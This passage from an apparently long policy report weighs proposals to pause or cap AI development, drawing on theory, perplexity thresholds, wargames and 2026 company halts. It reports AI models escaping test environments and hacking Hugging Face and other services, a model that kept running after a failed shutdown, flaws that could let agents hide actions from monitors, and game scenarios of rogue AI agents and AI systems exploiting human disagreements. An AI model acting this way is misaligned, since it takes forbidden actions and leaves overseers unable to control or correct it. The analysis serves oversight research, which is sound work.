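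In a theoretical paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which their understanding can improve with time alone. Amodei's plan relies heavily on learning by waiting. If the worst dangers appear only in more capable models, people may learn little about them from 90 more days with a weaker model.

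Koh and Sanguanmoo also provide the best theoretical support for a speed limit. They show that a cap on how much a technology can grow in a given period, adjusted by the regulator over time, gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the learning process. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later, which would solve the problem Kydland and Prescott identified. Amodei's waiting period differs from this cap because it limits how soon a company may use a new model for research, not how much better the model may be. A company could therefore respond by making larger improvements with each model, which the power to block models above a threshold would have to address.

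### OpenAI's limits on how far AI may exceed people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, would limit the leap itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose two principles for standards that AI developers would share:

- There should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as human abilities grow.
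- Before developers go beyond each new capability threshold, they should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards.

The first principle would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because Altman and Brockman think people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Most of the red lines described earlier prohibit particular dangers, such as self-replication or help with weapons, but this principle would restrict general intelligence even if nobody could name the danger. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

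The two would focus the first threshold on monitorability, people's ability to see what a model is doing and why. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

If developers followed the second principle strictly, a company that couldn't demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop at the threshold until it could. Under Amodei's waiting period, the company may proceed unless an agency objects, so the OpenAI rule is stricter as written. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the OpenAI rule relies on an agreement between companies, gives governments no specific role, and leaves open who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

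Commercial pressure makes such agreements fragile. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. OpenAI still wouldn't know this under an agreement that nobody verified.

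### Perplexity as a threshold

Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, testers give it a text that it did not see in training and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

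*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and the perplexity is e to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The middle column below converts these scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

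| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A later model, groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which he cannot identify |

A gain of ten percentage points in prediction took OpenAI's models from good conversation to new mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which score. A limit on perplexity, like one on computing power, would therefore give early warning of new capabilities without showing what they are. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would account for better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.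 It would also apply whether people or AI did the research, so regulators could avoid part of the dispute over what caused Anthropic's acceleration.

Pachocki expects that a limit will be needed soon. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

#### Four weaknesses

Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, because they train on different data and test on different texts. Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided the text into tokens the same way, and reported a score of 0.819. But OpenAI had given Microsoft special access to the text. Inspectors would need a common set of texts that no company could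 tailor its training to. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general ability would suggest, because of what OpenAI trained them on. A company that wanted to stay within a limit measured on code could therefore train on less code.

He also accepts that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. A government couldn't tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model could design a weapon, or how far it exceeded human intelligence, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

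A third weakness, more serious for a threshold, is that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly increased what models can do. thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

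Finally, part of any text is unpredictable, so a model's score can't fall below some floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, the same improvement in score will correspond to a larger leap in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of what was left. Evenly spaced thresholds would therefore permit larger and larger leaps.

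Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He suggests a possible milestone: a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the milestone has no agreed measure or verifier. Perplexity could be a useful early signal in a larger set of tests but would be a poor trigger on its own.

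### Is a slowdown in one country long enough?

Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe companies are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement, such as Plan A.

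Amodei's figures support part of this objection. Freedom Bunker reports that he believes American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six 60-day waits total 360 days, which would use up the whole lead if research stopped completely during them. If research continued at half speed, the waits would cause a 180-day delay, about half of a 12-month lead or all of a 6-month one. Waits that hardly slowed research would preserve the lead but gain little time for safety.

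Amodei would try to lengthen America's lead over China. InfoCom lists his proposals to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and algorithmic secrets. If these measures worked, American companies could be more careful without falling behind. The measures might also make China less willing to discuss a joint slowdown, which Lifland considers essential.

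Lifland also disagrees about how to set the pace, preferring a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research over rules that require better safeguards at each capability threshold. He doesn't see how officials could avoid disputed judgements about whether safeguards are good enough, given the current state of risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

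Häggström objects most strongly to the 14 days, which he finds almost too inadequate for words. He says Amodei won't adopt the longer period unless competitors are guaranteed to do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to delay doing so. Amodei's reluctance makes more sense if less careful companies would lead without Anthropic, but that argument would justify almost any pace competitors set.

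### The regulator and the incumbents

Critics in the industry are more worried about the agency. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and use them to keep out newcomers.

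The administrative process that Amodei wants would make the blocking power harder for officials to abuse but slower to use in an emergency. Anthropic's earlier framework partly eases the concern that regulation would favor incumbents, because it would exempt most start-ups. The Decoder reports that the framework would cover only developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. A challenger that grew large enough to threaten the leaders would still be covered, and by then the leaders would have had years to adapt to the rules and influence them.

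Fist and colleagues share the worry that a new regulator could concentrate power in a few companies, and they aren't sure that slowing development would do more good than harm. If slowing becomes necessary, they would first define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Beyond a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would delay fewer harmless models than a waiting period for every significant advance. However, it would again be difficult to prove that a threshold had been crossed, and a company that expected to win the race might reject the incentives.

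An agency might also be too weak. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk assessment requirement that a reluctant company could not game. He adds that companies have not fully kept their promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. An agency that relied on similarly limited access would have to decide whether to extend a waiting period without seeing everything the company knew.

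Congress must also be willing to pass the plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests that prospects could improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

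Amodei argues for slowing down instead of stopping because he worries that authoritarian states might build AI first, expects AI to bring great benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He has written that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he thinks a long halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He says Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely.

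The danger from authoritarian states is a reason not to stop alone, but it would largely disappear if they verifiably stopped too. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. AI's benefits would still count against such a pause, but how much weight they deserve depends on whether companies can build AI safely, and thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks they can.

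Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under such a law, Congress would decide in advance where development must end, whereas Amodei's promise to stop leaves that decision to Anthropic, the company that would lose the most by stopping.

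## Evidence from exercises and surveys

Players of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, have faced a choice like the one Amodei promises Anthropic would make. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost all of them, the facilitator asked the team about to release the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team chose to wait.

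### A race played 43 times

Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. Teams can also keep their moves secret. The facilitator works out the results, using dice where the outcome is uncertain. The race ends with AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

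Nobody waited, even though many players already knew about AI safety and company teams spent much of the game telling governments how important it was. The rules may be part of the reason, since teams had victory conditions and several often reached the final technology on the last turn, so waiting may have felt like losing.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final technology jointly. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. Other teams began negotiating only near the end, and those talks usually failed. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strong verification.

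In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the final technology. This is mixed evidence for deterrence by sabotage, because players were willing to attack but the prospect of an attack had not stopped the leader. The players also had no agreed escalation procedure like the one Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed in 2025, after these games had ended.

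Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from these attacks that an agreement should guarantee each state's autonomy, no matter who builds the technology first. A pause alone would not do this, because the weaker side could still expect to be dominated when work resumed. But the first state to build it could break the guarantee, so they think the agreement would need technical safeguards inside the AI systems and inspectors to confirm that developers had installed them.

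American elections also disrupted agreements, especially when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. This fits the earlier worry that a promise to pause may not bind the next president. The disruption may also reflect the role-playing, since even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties.

### When a crossing makes some people want to speed up

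RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises called "Day After" games. RAND's Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. In a typical two-hour run, ten to sixteen people play members of the US president's national security team and advise the president. Halfway through, the facilitator changes the situation, usually for the worse.

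*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario that closely resembles the opening case. The scenario is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Players first learn that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

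Players had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI development or slow China's, while those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

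The threshold crossing made some players want to accelerate, although most proposals treat such a crossing as a reason to slow down. Even a response fixed in advance might not be carried out in such a crisis if the president's advisers believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage.

### Shutting down without knowing who attacked

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercise runs that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

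In every run, players tried to shut down systems that might be infected, but doubted that the government could. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and get help from the companies that made or ran them, some of them abroad. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, because an attacker might control the software. They also wanted plans for cutting off infrastructure without catastrophic effects on the people who depended on it.

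Uncertainty about the attacker was just as serious, because the possible responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, players thought the United States should prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. An automatic response to "a major AI cyberattack" could therefore commit the government to the wrong course of action.

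Players found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. This suggests that governments could make those steps automatic and leave the rest for officials to decide once they know the cause.

All four groups wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI to be in place before any crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by the second turn. An incident channel that ran over ordinary networks would be least reliable in that kind of emergency.

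Even an AI disaster may not persuade officials to restrict AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states that might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better surveillance for biological threats, which would be useful whatever role AI had played.

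### European officials ask for thresholds

The clearest support for agreeing on thresholds in advance comes from exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The officials played cabinet members while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without clear triggers for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also found international negotiations too slow to help.

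The scenario gave them a reason to hesitate, because the state had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. A threshold agreed beforehand would make it easier to act against the company, since a minister could say that the rule left no choice. But the government would still depend on the developer's account if the developer's own report were the trigger.

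In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, with equivalent capabilities and few safeguards. The government lost the influence it had in the first turn, when it could at least pressure one company. If a threshold triggered a response only after release, the response would come too late for such a model.

These officials wanted an agreed point at which an incident becomes a national crisis, and international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They were asking for an escalation procedure, which is much weaker than an automatic halt.

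### Two games with different leaders

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises simulate the race to superintelligence, with one player acting as the AI systems. A participant in two of them reported that humanity won easily in the first, where an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international pause. In the second, China had those qualities, everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AI systems won easily.

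China had little to offer a leading country that didn't want to stop, and it could not persuade even partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. It also had little time, because the second game began about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. The result fits Fearon's bargaining model, in which the side that loses less without a deal can hold out longer.

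Two games can't show how often a pause would succeed. The organisers of the first had also decided that the American government would want a pause, which might be the hardest part to achieve in reality. The second game raised a problem for any negotiated response. Eventually every important player needed AI advisers, and the AI systems used disagreements between people to advance their own goals. Long talks would give AI systems more opportunities to do this.

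### Who played, and what they risked

| Exercise | Runs | Players | What counted as the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 a game, with some AI expertise in at least 39 games | A team was ready to deploy the final technology |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 a run by design | A company's claim to have reached AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total: 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts | A cyberattack that had already killed people |
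| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and other experts | A pandemic that had already begun |
| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Criminals were already using the model on a large scale |

In the last three exercises, the harm had already begun, so they show how officials might respond to a disaster but not whether the same people would stop a model that had only failed a test. Two Moonshots and Intelligence Rising come closer to testing that, and crossing a threshold did not reliably make people slow down in either one.

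Company teams that gave up the race did not lose their jobs or their investors' money, which should have made stopping easier than in real life. But nobody died when a team released dangerous AI, which made carrying on easier too. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the games can't show how often a real company would stop. If the choice to wait came up 40 times and the games were independent, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of such teams would wait, but that estimate would apply only to people playing this game.

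Organisers also influence what players can choose. RAND's players discuss options the scenario gives them, so their advice depends partly on those options. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and later wrote the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. The facilitators observed that players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. Most of the games took place in Britain or the United States, so this is better evidence of how the players imagined China than of how careful its government is.

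Finally, games leave little time for bargaining. RAND's games last two hours. CIGI, a Canadian research institute, ran the exercise behind its *AI National Security Scenarios* with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and it lasted only one day. Such short games can reveal a missing telephone line or legal power, but they can't show whether governments would reach a better agreement in the third month of talks. According to Girven, RAND's games are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict what will happen.

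### An experiment that would compare the two responses

None of these exercises compared an automatic halt directly with talks. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames, which would produce evidence about how people behave under pressure. Such a game could assign groups at random to one of three rules and give them all the same scenario:

1. Work stops for ninety days as soon as an evaluator reports a crossing.
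2. Work continues while the governments negotiate.
3. Work stops during the talks, and resumes only if both governments agree.

Some alarms would be false, and the players would not know which. The company team would see the test results first and could hide them. Organisers could pay players according to their results, so that stopping would reduce their pay. The organisers would record how quickly work stopped, how many crossings the company hid, how many harmless models the group halted, and whether the governments kept their agreement. In the earlier illustration, concealment could reverse the case for halting first. This experiment could measure how much concealment each rule causes, at least among players.

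Detecting a difference between rules would take many games. If dangerous work stopped in time in 30% of games under one rule and 60% under another, researchers would need about 42 games for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Testing three rules would require 126 games, about three times as many as the Intelligence Rising study covers but fewer than RAND has run. A smaller difference, such as 50% against 60%, would require nearly 390 games for each rule.

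### What a survey has to ask

Players in two of the Robot Insurgency runs wanted to know how the public would react to the crisis. A survey of a representative sample can measure this, but a game can't, because it has few players and organisers choose them for their expertise. Survey results depend heavily on which kind of halt the question describes.

Imagine a country where 20% of people want to halt AI development whatever happens. Another 25% would support a halt only if rival countries joined, and 20% only if tests showed that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold. The remaining 35% oppose any halt. These invented figures would give four different results:

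| Question | Halt now | Halt only after a dangerous crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Our country stops alone | 20% | 40% |
| Rival countries stop too | 45% | 65% |

Support would range from 20% to 65% without anyone changing their mind. Campaigners for a halt could report that nearly two-thirds of the public supported one, and opponents that four-fifths rejected one. A question about stopping AI "until it is safe" would be even harder to interpret, because some people would take it to mean a short delay and others a permanent ban.

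Even the 65% would not show support for an automatic halt, because respondents might want their government to negotiate first or to decide for itself whether the test was right. A survey would have to offer those choices and explain the drawbacks of each, including the risk of a false alarm. Researchers could test how firmly people held their views by describing the drawbacks to only half the sample, though respondents, like players in an exercise, would lose nothing by supporting a halt.

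Surveys of experts need the same distinctions, and their results can depend on which experts are asked. Researchers at AI companies know the technology best but could lose money or work if development were halted, while people who study AI risk may have chosen that field because they were already worried. The interviews with AI researchers described earlier help explain why experts disagree about red lines, but they can't show how common each view is in the field.

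## Evidence from companies: what they did when thresholds were crossed

Unlike players in an exercise, AI companies lose time and money when they stop work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work more than once, and OpenAI gave one of its models the highest risk rating in its safety rules. Both companies had said years earlier what they would do in such cases, but had since weakened those promises.

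### The promises and how they changed

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a policy of testing models for dangerous capabilities and providing a "spectrum of actions" against catastrophic risks. The company already had a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability level but did not decide whether to train them. OpenAI published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, that December. They initially barred the release of any model the company rated above medium risk.

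OpenAI relaxed this rule in April 2025. According to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and might even release a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments, while other specialists praised the clearer risk categories.

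Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

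Some supporters of these policies had never expected the commitments to be unbreakable. They saw the commitments partly as a way to test measures that legislators could later require, and a measure is easier to write into law when several companies already practise it. But a voluntary pause is a poor test of how a compulsory one would work.

Both revisions made a company's restraint depend on its competitors. This is reasonable for each company alone, but if every developer may continue when another does, one that refuses to stop can free all the others from their commitments. Kydland and Prescott's argument is a reason to expect that once the model exists, a company will weaken its promise to halt. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their promises sooner. OpenAI did so about 16 months before it thought a model might be at the critical level, and Anthropic did so more than eight months before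 it told investors that it had met its threshold for the pace of research.

### The Hugging Face incident

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models on 21 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

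OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review that followed. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the models had done, and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a case on 5 August. On 18 September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

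A response that waited for the company's announcement would have started about a week late at OpenAI and about four months late at Google. Google's delay, whether the company concealed the break-ins or found them late, falls within the 60 to 180 days assumed in the earlier illustration for outsiders to find a hidden crossing.

### The first pauses

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided task by task what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks, for its latest models meant for release. The largest planned RL run stayed paused longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

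eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Sam Altman told TIME the decision to slow development was not about a single incident. He said OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule for responding to alarms. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams are therefore expected to stop when they are unsure, as developers would be under a treaty that put the burden of proof on them, but the pause still depends on people to carry it out. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20%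 to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic also suspended cyber evaluations by outside organisations, which removed one source of accidents but reduced what outsiders could learn about its models' capabilities.

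Neither company stopped developing AI. Dan Shipper, head of the software company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the laboratories were finding the problem more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. If he is right, two weeks would be enough to repair a test environment but probably not to correct the models' behaviour.

### Astra crosses OpenAI's critical level

While the August pauses were under way, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

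- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

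The framework calls for a halt when AI that speeds up its own development reaches the critical level, until adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the requirement for Astra's cyber capabilities as stronger safeguards during development and before release. These had to prevent criminals from using the model and contain any attack it might start by itself. OpenAI could therefore keep working on Astra wherever the safeguards were in place.

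On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large RL run it had held back. Four days later it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to get that rating, and stated in the same document that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI didn't stop anything when it confirmed that the threshold had been crossed, because it had already acted 25 days earlier, when it only suspected a crossing. Acting on suspicion avoided the kind of dispute that METR and Anthropic had over the pace of research.

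But OpenAI made both judgements itself. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. In a second set of tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. That difference is impressive unless Astra recognised that it was being tested, which would make the result much weaker evidence.

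On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities. Monitors in the released version can interrupt a task that looks unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may then review the action and let it continue, but for companies that connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems.

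### The September pause and a shutdown that failed

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed staff for its most serious alerts.

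This is the clearest test of an automatic response among the companies' halts, and the response did not work. One failure can't show how often such systems fail, but this one happened after the crossing was quickly detected, and proposals for automatic shutdowns mostly discuss detection. An agreement that relied on a shutdown system would need regular unannounced drills in which inspectors triggered the system and timed how long the model took to stop.

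OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also links the decision to the discovery that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks.

To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways. The company fixed the flaws they found, restricted internet access further, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

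Outsiders had little way to judge whether this was long enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

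OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. A rival government that had paused its own projects in response and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have stayed paused for those 22 days while OpenAI trained. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 13% in 22 days, twice the growth that an 11-day pause could have prevented.

#### The shelved successor

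On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. A good result for one model evidently did not guarantee a good result for the next version, so each version would need its own assessment.

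This decision had an obvious commercial cost, but the cost of the training pauses is harder to estimate from outside. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers. A company in that position can use some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve customers. Altman and Brockman nevertheless wrote that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", and outsiders don't have the figures to check this.

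### Anthropic delays a model without an incident

Anthropic's decision in November was different because it did not follow an accident. The company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive. The delay came with the 14-day waiting period and a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

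Anthropic used the delay to move technical staff to security and alignment work and to set up computers that better protect model weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January. He did not say what would satisfy him, so competitors and governments could not tell in advance when training would start.

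WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may well have lost part of its lead through the delay. The delay probably postponed dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks, since the modelling Lifland reported gave a figure of two or three days.

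Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after its stock market debut. This is weak evidence that the market approved of the delay, because many things move a newly listed share, especially in a month of heavy selling in AI stocks. But it is evidence that a listed company can announce a delay without its share price immediately collapsing.

### What started and ended each halt

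| Halt in 2026 | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting | Part played by governments or rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Attack by its own models, and signs that Astra might be Critical | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | New security requirements in place and more evidence of alignment | None known; outside evaluators studied the incident |
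| OpenAI, Astra | Company could not rule out the Critical level | OpenAI, under its framework | Work with Astra that lacked stricter controls | From 7 August until each task met the controls | Each task had to meet the controls | Government agencies were to test the model |
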